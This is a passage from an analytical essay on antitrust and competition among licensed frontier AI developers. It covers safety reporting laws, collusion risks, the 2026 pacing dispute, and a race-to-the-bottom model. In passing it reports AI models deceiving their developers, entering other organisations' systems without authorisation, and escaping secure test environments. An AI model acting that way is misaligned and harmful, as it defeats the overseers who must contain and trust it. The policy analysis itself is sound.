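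American authorities once offered a clearer rule. Under policy statements from 1996, written for health care but widely used elsewhere, they would not normally challenge a survey run by a third party if the data were more than three months old and each published figure combined data from at least five firms, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of it. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission did so in July. In December 2024 both agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them.

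The Justice Department's suit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords using data they share, gives some idea of the current American position. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may train its models only on private rental data that is at least 12 months old, four times the age the 1996 statements required.

Four licensees could never have met the five-firm rule. With only two, each could subtract its own sales from a published total and learn the other's exactly, and with three, each would learn the combined sales of the other two. Even a total that conceals individual firms' sales can help them avoid mistaken price wars, as a version of Green and Porter's model showed. So a regulator of four licensees could not make an information exchange safe merely by publishing averages.

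Authorities also consider what the information is about. The European Commission treats private exchanges about future prices or output as so likely to harm competition that it need not prove any effect. It treats exchanges about production capacity and future product features that matter to consumers the same way. Two AI developers that privately told each other what their next models would be able to do could therefore break European law even if they never discussed prices.

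## What safety reporting duties would reveal to competitors

Several governments now require AI developers to publish some information that European competition law might forbid them to share with each other privately. A safety reporting duty is a legal or licence requirement to disclose a model's capabilities, tests, safeguards or incidents to a regulator or the public. It lets outsiders check whether a model is safe, but competitors can also read whatever the developer publishes. Whether these disclosures could help licensees collude depends on what each duty covers, who receives the information and when.

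### The three American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must each publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased models from theft. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

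The company must also publish a report on each new model by the day it is released. The report gives the release date, intended uses and restrictions, summarises the company's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explains how far outside evaluators took part. The company may redact trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. About every three months, large developers send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which can include unreleased models. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From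 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary of incidents that omits company names.

There may be few incidents to summarise, because the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. An event that hurts nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model deceived its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

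New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires almost the same framework, release report and confidential summaries, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them. A private company must list everyone who holds 5% or more, which would help a regulator count independent rivals. A listed company need only name holders of 50% or more, so Anthropic would not have to name Amazon or Google. Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act lets a new state office write further rules, so the duties may grow.

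Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law is the first of the three to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Otherwise the law closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

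According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world. Only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the threshold stays fixed, many companies well behind the frontier will therefore have to publish reports too.

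### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI has developers disclose more to officials and less to the public. Developers can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and, by the time they put a model on the market, a detailed report on its risks. They publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. They have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. Officials can also ask how much computing power went into training a model.

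The European framework must also include, as far as possible, the company's estimate of when it will have a model in a higher risk category than any it has built. Of all the information these laws and pledges cover, this estimate comes closest to a development timetable, and it would be valuable to a rival if it appeared in the published summary.

The White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities works mainly inside each company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the model, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports. The accord, signed on 29 September, does not require companies to publish these reports, although it leaves open turning the steps into law later. The deadlines set in December added one public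 element, a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls, which Stan reports each company is due to announce by the end of the month.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. After the signing, Nvidia's chief executive described developers as "moving together as one", according to Duball. These meetings probably matter more than any report to a regulator worried about collusion, because a little talking kept prices up for a long time among four sellers in the laboratory.

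### What a rival could monitor

The table sorts these disclosures by what a competitor might want to know. The last column is inference, because nobody has measured how rivals use the reports.

| Subject | Published | Seen only by officials or directors | Likely value to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Release dates | The date of each model, at or before its release | European forecasts of riskier models | Low, unless companies publish well in advance |
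| Training scale | Only that a model passed the legal threshold | Computing power used, if European officials ask | Low |
| Capability levels | Summaries of dangerous-capability tests at release | Assessments of models in internal use | Moderate |
| Safeguards | The framework, and changes to it within 30 days | Full European framework, auditors' reports under the accord | Moderate |
| Safety spending | Nothing | No specific figure | Low |
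| Incidents | Yearly totals without names | Individual reports within days | Low |

Safety reports don't help rivals monitor list prices, which they can already read on a company's website as soon as they change. The reports also don't reveal secret discounts, since a model's risk assessment doesn't need to include what a particular customer pays for it. If licensees were colluding on price, these laws would therefore make cheating no easier or harder to detect.

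Rivals could learn more about release timing, mainly from reports on unreleased models. Suppose one of four licensees has a stronger model ready, and the others would need six months to match it. If it released the model, it would earn an extra $10 million a month until they caught up. From then on, it would earn $2 million a month less than if it had withheld the model, because all four would be spending more to compete. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, releasing the model is profitable only if the lead lasts at least four months.

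If the other three learn of the model on its release day, the lead lasts six months and the company gains by going first. If they had read about it three months earlier in a published assessment of internal models, they could have started work then, cutting the lead to three months, and the company would do better to keep waiting. The confidentiality of the quarterly summaries in California and New York may therefore do more to protect rivalry than any other part of those laws. This too is inference, and it applies only if the licensees would otherwise hold back. If they were already racing, early notice would help the followers catch up and reduce the leader's reward for investing.

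Safety effort is harder to observe than price or release dates. None of these laws requires a company to publish how much it spends on safety or how many people work on it, so rivals have to infer effort from the framework and the test results. A company could publish an impressive framework and assign few people to carry it out. Auditors might notice, but under the White House accord they report to the company's own directors.

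Rivals may learn about incidents sooner from the news or from one another than from regulators. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. It is unclear whether any of these would meet California's definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, published a brief on information sharing and incident reporting in May 2026. If companies exchanged incident details through a private body like this, their customers would not see them.

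### Whether reports would help licensees collude

A safety report makes collusion easier only if its information is new to rivals, arrives early enough to matter, can be compared between firms, and concerns conduct that rivals can respond to. Current reports meet these conditions unevenly.

Much of what companies must publish was already public. According to SB 53, the major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Once a model is on sale, a competitor can also buy access and test its abilities and many of its safeguards within hours. A competitor cannot easily test a version without safeguards or see how a company judged a borderline risk, so the summaries of risk assessments are the part most likely to be new. The case is closer to German petrol than to Danish concrete, because rivals already knew most of the facts before the law required anyone to publish them.

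The timing of a report matters only relative to how quickly rivals could use it. Danish concrete firms coordinated using figures that were three months old, so a 30-day deadline for publishing changes to a framework is easily short enough for rivals to coordinate. A report published on release day gives rivals no advance notice of the release. A regulator could unintentionally give them that notice by requiring licensed companies to publish their risk assessments for public comment 60 days before release. The 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 avoid this problem only as long as officials keep what they learn confidential.

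The reports are only loosely comparable. The three state laws share a template, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard, so the reports will probably cover the same subjects. But each company sets its own risk thresholds and chooses its own tests. One may report that a model gave "limited" help to a novice trying to make a weapon, while another reports a score on a laboratory exam. Petrol retailers in Perth, by contrast, only had to compare a price in cents. Common tests would make the reports easier to compare, and therefore much more useful to both the public and rivals. The standards that the White House signatories plan to write together could have this effect.

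Even with perfect information, rivals may be unable to respond quickly. They can match a price cut in a day, but a new safeguard can take months to build, and a stronger model can take even longer. In the illustrative calculation with a 39% yearly chance of a breakthrough, if reports shortened the time before rivals responded from 12 months to three, the number of firms that could collude would rise from two to six. If the delay came from slow engineering rather than from learning late what rivals had done, reports would not shorten it, and the number would stay at two.

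Rivals can also learn from a published framework how a company would retaliate. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Under SB 53, a large developer that relaxed its framework for this reason would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days. Its rivals would then know that it had responded to them and why, whereas petrol retailers in Perth could only guess this from price movements.

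But this threat is to punish a company for lowering its safeguards, so it might keep safety effort up instead of holding it down. Transparency helps firms sustain whatever conduct they expect of one another, whether that is spending no more than the licence requires or releasing nothing without strong protection. Reports make departures from either easier to see, and these laws don't determine which departures rivals would punish.

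These points suggest that present reporting duties would do little to help licensees collude on price and somewhat more to help them collude on safety effort or release timing. The conclusion about price is more certain because it follows directly from the absence of price data, while the other is inferred from theory and other industries.

No published study appears to have tested whether safety reporting changes how AI developers compete. A good test would be hard to design because the same companies sell everywhere, so there are no frontier developers outside the rules to compare them with. Economists could compare companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, but those are not the companies a government would license. They could also examine whether developers' safeguards or release dates became more alike after January 2026. But the models, the threats and several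 other rules changed in the same year, so greater similarity would be weak evidence of collusion.

### How reports could make companies compete on safety

Without safety reports, developers might not compete on safety at all, so there would be no rivalry for collusion to suppress. A hospital can test a model's medical answers before buying, but it cannot easily tell how well the model resists a determined attacker. If customers cannot see the difference, a developer gains no business by spending more on safeguards, so it will spend little even if it expects no retaliation from rivals. SB 53 includes a legislative finding that greater transparency can advance competition, which is most plausible for competition on safety.

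Suppose better safeguards would cost a licensee $1 million a month. They would attract customers from the other three licensees until those companies built equally good ones. All four would then pay the extra cost, and none would have more customers than before. The table shows how long the lead must last for the improvement to be profitable, again with a monthly discount factor of 0.95.

| Extra monthly profit from new customers, before the cost of the safeguards | Shortest lead that makes the improvement pay |
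|---|---|
| $1 million or less | It never pays |
| $2 million | 14 months |
| $3 million | 8 months |
| $6 million | 4 months |
| $11 million | 2 months |

A public report might raise the company's monthly gain from $2 million to $6 million by showing customers which company is safer, and shorten its lead from 12 months to five by showing rivals what to copy. In that case the company would improve its safeguards with the report but not without it, even though rivals would catch up sooner. If rivals read the report but customers ignored it, the lead would shrink and the monthly gain would stay the same.

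The outcome therefore depends on who reads the reports, as it did with petrol prices in Chile and Germany. Large buyers such as banks employ people who can read a technical risk summary, and some may need one for their own regulators or insurers. Individual subscribers are unlikely to read a long document about biological weapons. The people most at risk from a catastrophe may not be customers, in which case they can respond only through politics or the courts. For them, a report is useful for holding the company to account, whatever its effect on competition.

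### Designs that limit what rivals learn

A licensing authority could require more information than current laws do without giving all of it to competitors. The designs below differ in how much the public would lose.

Confidential filing protects rivalry best when the information is about unreleased models. California restricts the internal-use summaries to officials with a specific need to know, and New York has a similar rule. But the public then has to trust officials to understand the reports and act on them. If an agency read about a dangerous internal model and did nothing, voters might never find out. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to publish what it decided and why, without the technical details. It could also let an independent inspector read the full files.

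Delaying publication works less well. The capability lead has typically lasted about seven weeks, so competitors would learn little about the current race from test results published after six months. But by then many customers would have moved to a newer model, and the public would have been exposed to any dangerous ability for months before learning about it. Safety frameworks change more slowly, so a rival could still use an old one to predict a company's behaviour. Delay therefore suits fast-changing details, such as how much computing power a training run used, better than it suits policies or incidents.

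Aggregating incident reports works poorly in a market with four or five companies. Suppose an agency reports that licensees had three incidents last year. A company that had one of them knows that its competitors had the other two, while customers know only the total, so no company can win business by having a clean record. Readers might also be able to identify a company from a distinctive incident, even if the report doesn't name it. Totals still help legislators judge whether the industry as a whole is becoming safer, which is the main purpose of the yearly reports that California and New York will produce.

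Publishing results but not plans would sacrifice less. Each company would report what its released models can do, how it tested them and what went wrong, under its own name and without delay. Forecasts, release dates and descriptions of unfinished models would go only to the regulator. Customers could still compare companies, but rivals would learn about a model only when it was released. SB 53 comes close to this because it ties the public report to a model's release.

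If companies' plans stayed confidential, the public could not object before a company built or released something dangerous, or hold it to a timetable for better safeguards. The roadmaps due under the White House accord instead disclose future controls and when to expect them, so the public can see when a company breaks a promise. But a company that planned to strengthen its safeguards early could also see that its rivals had no such plans, and decide to wait. A regulator could ask for public commitments tied to a model's abilities instead of to dates, such as a promise not to release a model that passes a certain test until specified protections are in place. The public could then hold companies to a standard without rivals learning when each company planned to add safeguards.

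Any of these designs could fail if auditors passed confidential information between companies. A few specialist firms may end up auditing all the licensees, and an auditor who had seen four companies' unreleased results could reveal to one client, even by accident, how far ahead another was. Some cartels have relied on a trusted intermediary, so a shared adviser is a known risk. Licences could require a separate audit team for each company and forbid auditors from selling commercial advice to any of them. These rules would make audits more expensive, and a team that saw only one company's models would be slower to recognise a problem that another team had already seen.

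## Coordinating on safety and pace instead of price

Companies that share auditors and safety standards have a legitimate reason to talk, but talks about safety can turn into an understanding about how much each company will do. Licensees could then limit safeguards or research, or delay releases, while still competing on price. In 2026 American consumers accused four AI developers of making such an agreement, and the developers' stated aim was to make AI safer.

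### Colluding on one thing and competing on another

Economists call a market semicollusive if firms collude in one respect and compete in another. Collusion that makes each customer worth more also makes firms compete harder for customers.

Suppose that the four licensees' models differ, and that customers divide among them in proportion to what each company spends on research. If the companies collude on a price of $10, they earn $24 million a month between them before research costs. A company that spends x million dollars a month, when the other three spend y million in total, makes a profit in millions of

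24 × x/(x + y) − x.

Once each company spends $4.5 million on research, none can gain by changing its own budget. Each then keeps $1.5 million, and research takes up three-quarters of what the group earned by colluding. If the companies also compete on price and the price falls to $7, each spends $2.25 million on research and keeps $0.75 million.

| Monthly profit of each company | Price of $7 | Price of $10 |
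|---|---|---|
| Each chooses its own research budget | $0.75m | $1.5m |
| All spend half as much on research | $1.9m | $3.8m |

In this example the companies would gain more by halving research than by raising the price, as long as slower progress did not drive customers away. Customers would still pay the competitive price, but for models that improved more slowly.

Fershtman and Gandal showed in *Disadvantageous Semicollusion* (1994) that firms can lose by colluding on price. If each firm's share of the collusive profit depends on how much it has invested, the firms may invest so heavily that they would have earned more by competing on price too. Röller and Steen (2006) studied a legal Norwegian cement cartel that divided the home market according to capacity. Its members built far more capacity than Norway needed and exported the surplus cement at a loss.

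Coordinating on research can raise or lower spending on it. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) modelled two firms that choose their research budgets jointly and then compete on output. In their model, coordination raises spending if more than half the benefit of each firm's research spills over to the other, and lowers it if less than half does. A firm acting alone ignores what its rival gains from its discoveries, but it also ignores the customers its rival loses as a result. If developers publish safety techniques and keep methods for improving capability secret, joint planning might increase work on safety and reduce work on capability.

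### Two cases against carmakers

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, and shared patents free of charge. The government said they had also agreed to install new devices only on dates they set together. In 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent suppliers, they fitted their own to the 1966 models.

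The companies settled that October without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the allegations. The settlement forbade them to agree on installation dates or exchange confidential research on pollution controls. For ten years it also restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards, so a regulator who asked what was feasible would get several answers.

In the European case, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group admitted coordinating on how their diesel cars cleaned exhaust. They held regular technical meetings on the subject from 2009 to 2014. Their cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would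 clean exhaust beyond the legal requirement, although the technology allowed it.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million for a cartel that restricted technical development. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before treated a restriction on technical development alone as a cartel, and it reduced the fines for that reason. It also told the companies which parts of their talks were acceptable, such as standardising the filler neck of the AdBlue tank.

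The legal limit gave the German carmakers an obvious level of effort to settle on, which firms colluding on quality usually lack. A licence that specified minimum safeguards would give AI developers a similar reference point. The minimum would still protect the public from weaker safeguards, but a regulator would need to watch for licensees that all met it and never exceeded it.

Authorities have also investigated carmakers for agreeing to do more than the law required. In 2019 the Justice Department examined whether Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had broken competition law by agreeing with California on stricter emission limits than the federal government wanted. It closed the investigation in February 2020 without taking action. Companies may therefore face an investigation even when their agreement has a good purpose.

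### Talking to rivals in public

The carmakers met in private, but firms can also coordinate through public announcements. Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022) studied American airlines' quarterly calls with investors from the early 2000s to 2016. Executives often praised "capacity discipline", which meant restraint in adding seats. The economists searched the call transcripts for mentions of this idea and compared them with the number of seats on each route.

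The large traditional airlines on a route offered about 2% fewer seats when all of them had talked about capacity discipline, but not when only some had. If executives had just been telling investors about plans they would have carried out anyway, each airline's statement should have preceded a cut regardless of what the others said. The pattern is hard to explain by independent planning, although the airlines may have been responding to a shared condition that the economists could not observe. In 2018, American paid $45 million and Southwest paid $15 million to settle claims that they had colluded on capacity, without admitting liability.

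An unanswered proposal can be unlawful too. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, which printed newspaper advertising inserts, described on an investor call the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, under a statute that does not require an agreement, and Valassis settled in 2006.

### The pacing dispute of 2026

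Pacing means deliberately slowing the development or release of more capable models. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the developer Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's statement that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July employees of frontier developers published an open statement about pacing.

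Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and training. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination in the second step was legally difficult and would need government support. He asked in the essay for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

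Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public the same day. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Two days later he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

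Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said on 15 September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought regulation and antitrust exemptions together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. On social media, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

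On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* they allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They seek an injunction and triple damages on behalf of a nationwide class of paying customers. They do not object to the companies' lobbying for regulation or an exemption, which American law generally protects.

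Eleven days later the White House brought most of the same companies together to sign its accord on safety controls, but the administration still opposed an exemption. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

The latest step came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei described these actions as voluntary and unilateral, and proposed legislation that would set speed limits for the whole industry.

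### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Under the per se rule, they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without hearing the justification. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause risks falling under the per se rule because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

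A court that applied the rule of reason might still refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that exempting dangerous goods and services from the Sherman Act would amount to repealing it.

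The decision leaves room for cooperation that improves competition. Common tests could help customers compare models, and a shared warning about a security flaw could improve every company's product without limiting what any of them sold. In 2014 the two federal agencies said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to break the law. Developers would find it much harder to defend an agreement to release models less often, because its benefit would come from reducing competition. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic risks more leniently, since they fall largely on people who are not customers, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

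### Which steps were unilateral

The subscribers' case depends on whether public statements can form an agreement. Stan reports that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, the rivals' responses as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

The Supreme Court has inferred an agreement from similar behaviour. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors changed their terms substantially, and the court held that it was enough for each to join in knowing that the others had also been invited. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the court required plaintiffs to allege facts that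 suggest an agreement, because companies may act alike for independent reasons.

The AI companies' replies are weaker evidence than the distributors' conduct, because welcoming a proposal does not commit a company to a particular limit, and Altman's specific promise was about evaluators. The weeks of joint work matter more, but their legal meaning depends on what the companies discussed. The table describes each step as closely as public information allows.

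| Date in 2026 | Step | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic expects to pause if others verifiably do | Conditional proposal, made in public |
| July | Employees publish a statement | Act of individuals, which does not bind their employers |
| 12 September | Anthropic commits to outside evaluators | Unilateral |
| 12 September | OpenAI says it will match the commitment | Unilateral, unless each promise depends on the other |
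| Before 15 September | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work together | Direct communication; an agreement on pace if they settled any limits |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Open agreement on safety controls |
| 30 November | Anthropic postpones training | Unilateral |

The White House's involvement does not by itself protect the accord from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved their programme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal procedure that the companies had not used. The AI accord is easier to defend because it concerns audits and internal controls, but that defence would not cover an understanding about release dates reached at one of its meetings.

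Anthropic's delay is the hardest step for an economist to classify. A company that postpones training because it distrusts its own model is acting independently, even if its rivals later do the same. If it would prefer to train now and waits only because it expects rivals to answer a new model with their own, it is colluding tacitly. Anthropic moved first and alone, but so did BP when it taught Perth's petrol retailers a common pricing pattern. Anthropic's behaviour in January may reveal more than its stated reasons. If it resumes training once its security work is finished, whatever OpenAI and Google have done, the delay was probably independent. If it extends or ends the delay depending on whether they have slowed down, the delay will look more like an invitation to coordinate.

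Several companies could also slow down at once because they face the same danger. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. A rival that read the report and stopped to check its own systems would not be colluding. OpenAI may want to go further, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a section on its interest in pacing.

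### Why verification helps both safety and collusion

Few companies would pause if they could not check that their rivals had stopped. Felstead cites the 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to suspend large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

Reliable inspection would reduce the incentive to break a pause in secret. In the earlier example of a licensee with a stronger model ready, going first was worthwhile only if the lead lasted at least four months. Suppose the four companies have paused training and one secretly resumes. Its lead will last about as long as the others remain unaware. The company gains by cheating if they take six months to find out, but it does better to keep the pause if on-site evaluators tell them within a month.

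The calculation is the same whether the companies paused to repair a dangerous flaw or to save money on research. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. They would be equally useful to a cartel on research, which Ivaldi and colleagues thought very unlikely mainly because companies have difficulty observing their rivals' projects. A cap on licences would strengthen the effect by keeping out companies that had not joined the pause.

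Verification also creates a legal problem. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it. Other developers are notified and pause work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. The antitrust risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and high if they all sign a contract. Having each company sign separately with the same auditor is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test would still restrict its rivals' output. The terms that make the pause dependable, including inspections and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

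A regulator could make verification less likely to help companies collude by controlling who receives the evaluation results. If evaluators reported only to a public agency, and the agency told each company whether it could continue, rivals would not need to see one another's training plans. They would, however, have to trust the agency to catch cheats. The agency could also set the pause to end when a model passed a specified test, whereas a cartel would have no reason to end its pause.

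Like safety reports, a verified pause would tell firms little about one another's prices, but regular meetings carry a greater risk of collusion. In 1993, the US Justice Department made secret collusion riskier by making its leniency policy for cartel members more generous. Sovinsky and Helland found that firms then became about a third less likely to join joint research ventures in telecommunications and in computers and semiconductors. The value of sharing research had not changed, which suggests that some firms had used the ventures partly to collude. The evidence is indirect, since the economists inferred collusion from which firms joined and did not observe prices.

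### Whether to create a safe harbour

A safe harbour legally protects specified conduct from prosecution or lawsuits. Felstead argues for a narrow one because uncertainty deters companies even from cooperation that would survive in court. The agencies could describe when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when a model exceeds a defined level of danger, since companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Felstead opposes any general exemption and wants conditions that would prevent companies from using safety talks to hide ordinary collusion.

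Critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf adds that Anthropic was leading the race when it proposed slowing down. A leader has less to gain from the next advance and more to lose if someone overtakes it, so slowing down serves its commercial interest as well as its interest in safety. The safety argument may still be right, but this overlap is a reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the limits.

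Many antitrust specialists think existing law is adequate. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert noted that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting officials accept any loss of competition in exchange for safety, partly because of *Professional Engineers*.

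Guidance would solve only part of the problem. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint inquiry into replacing the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in 2024, and in November the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance. Even clear guidance would not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs, and private plaintiffs brought *Buist*. A letter from the Justice Department might persuade a judge, but only Congress can remove the risk of triple damages.

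*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that at one point earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence bill. The effort is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. When the subscribers sued on 18 September, they stated that Congress had still not enacted an exemption.

Two older statutes offer models. A 1984 law guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the agencies. It is better suited to companies that want to develop safeguards together than to companies that want to do less research. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a government-sponsored voluntary agreement for national defence. The attorney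 general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure for medical supplies during the pandemic, but no one has tested whether a pause in AI training would qualify.

Legal limits would also suit a licensed oligopoly better than letting licensees negotiate their own. A licensing authority could order a pause after a failed test, apply it to every licensee and publish its reasons, without any agreement among the companies. It could still misjudge the risk or favour one company. An antitrust waiver would let the companies set limits that they profit from, and an American waiver would not protect them abroad. Constantin points out that they could not request one in Europe, where companies have had to judge for themselves since 2004 whether their agreements qualify for an exemption.

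## Whether more rivals make AI development less safe

If a regulator issues enough licences to keep companies competing, they may compete by cutting safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how a company that delays a release for extra tests may lose customers to a less cautious one. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic make a similar argument for common industry standards, which they say could prevent a "race to the bottom". If they are right, licensing enough companies to prevent collusion may also make AI development dangerous.

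### A race in which the winner sets the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this problem. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest x − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works, so only the winner's precautions directly affect the risk.

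A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

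s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

More teams therefore mean less safety. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it gives up little by making its own victory riskier.

If every team knows every team's capability and e is 1, the most capable team always wins, but its lead over the second team limits how careful it can be. If it is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2, and would prefer an almost 20% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, at which point the second team would have to abandon all precautions to win.

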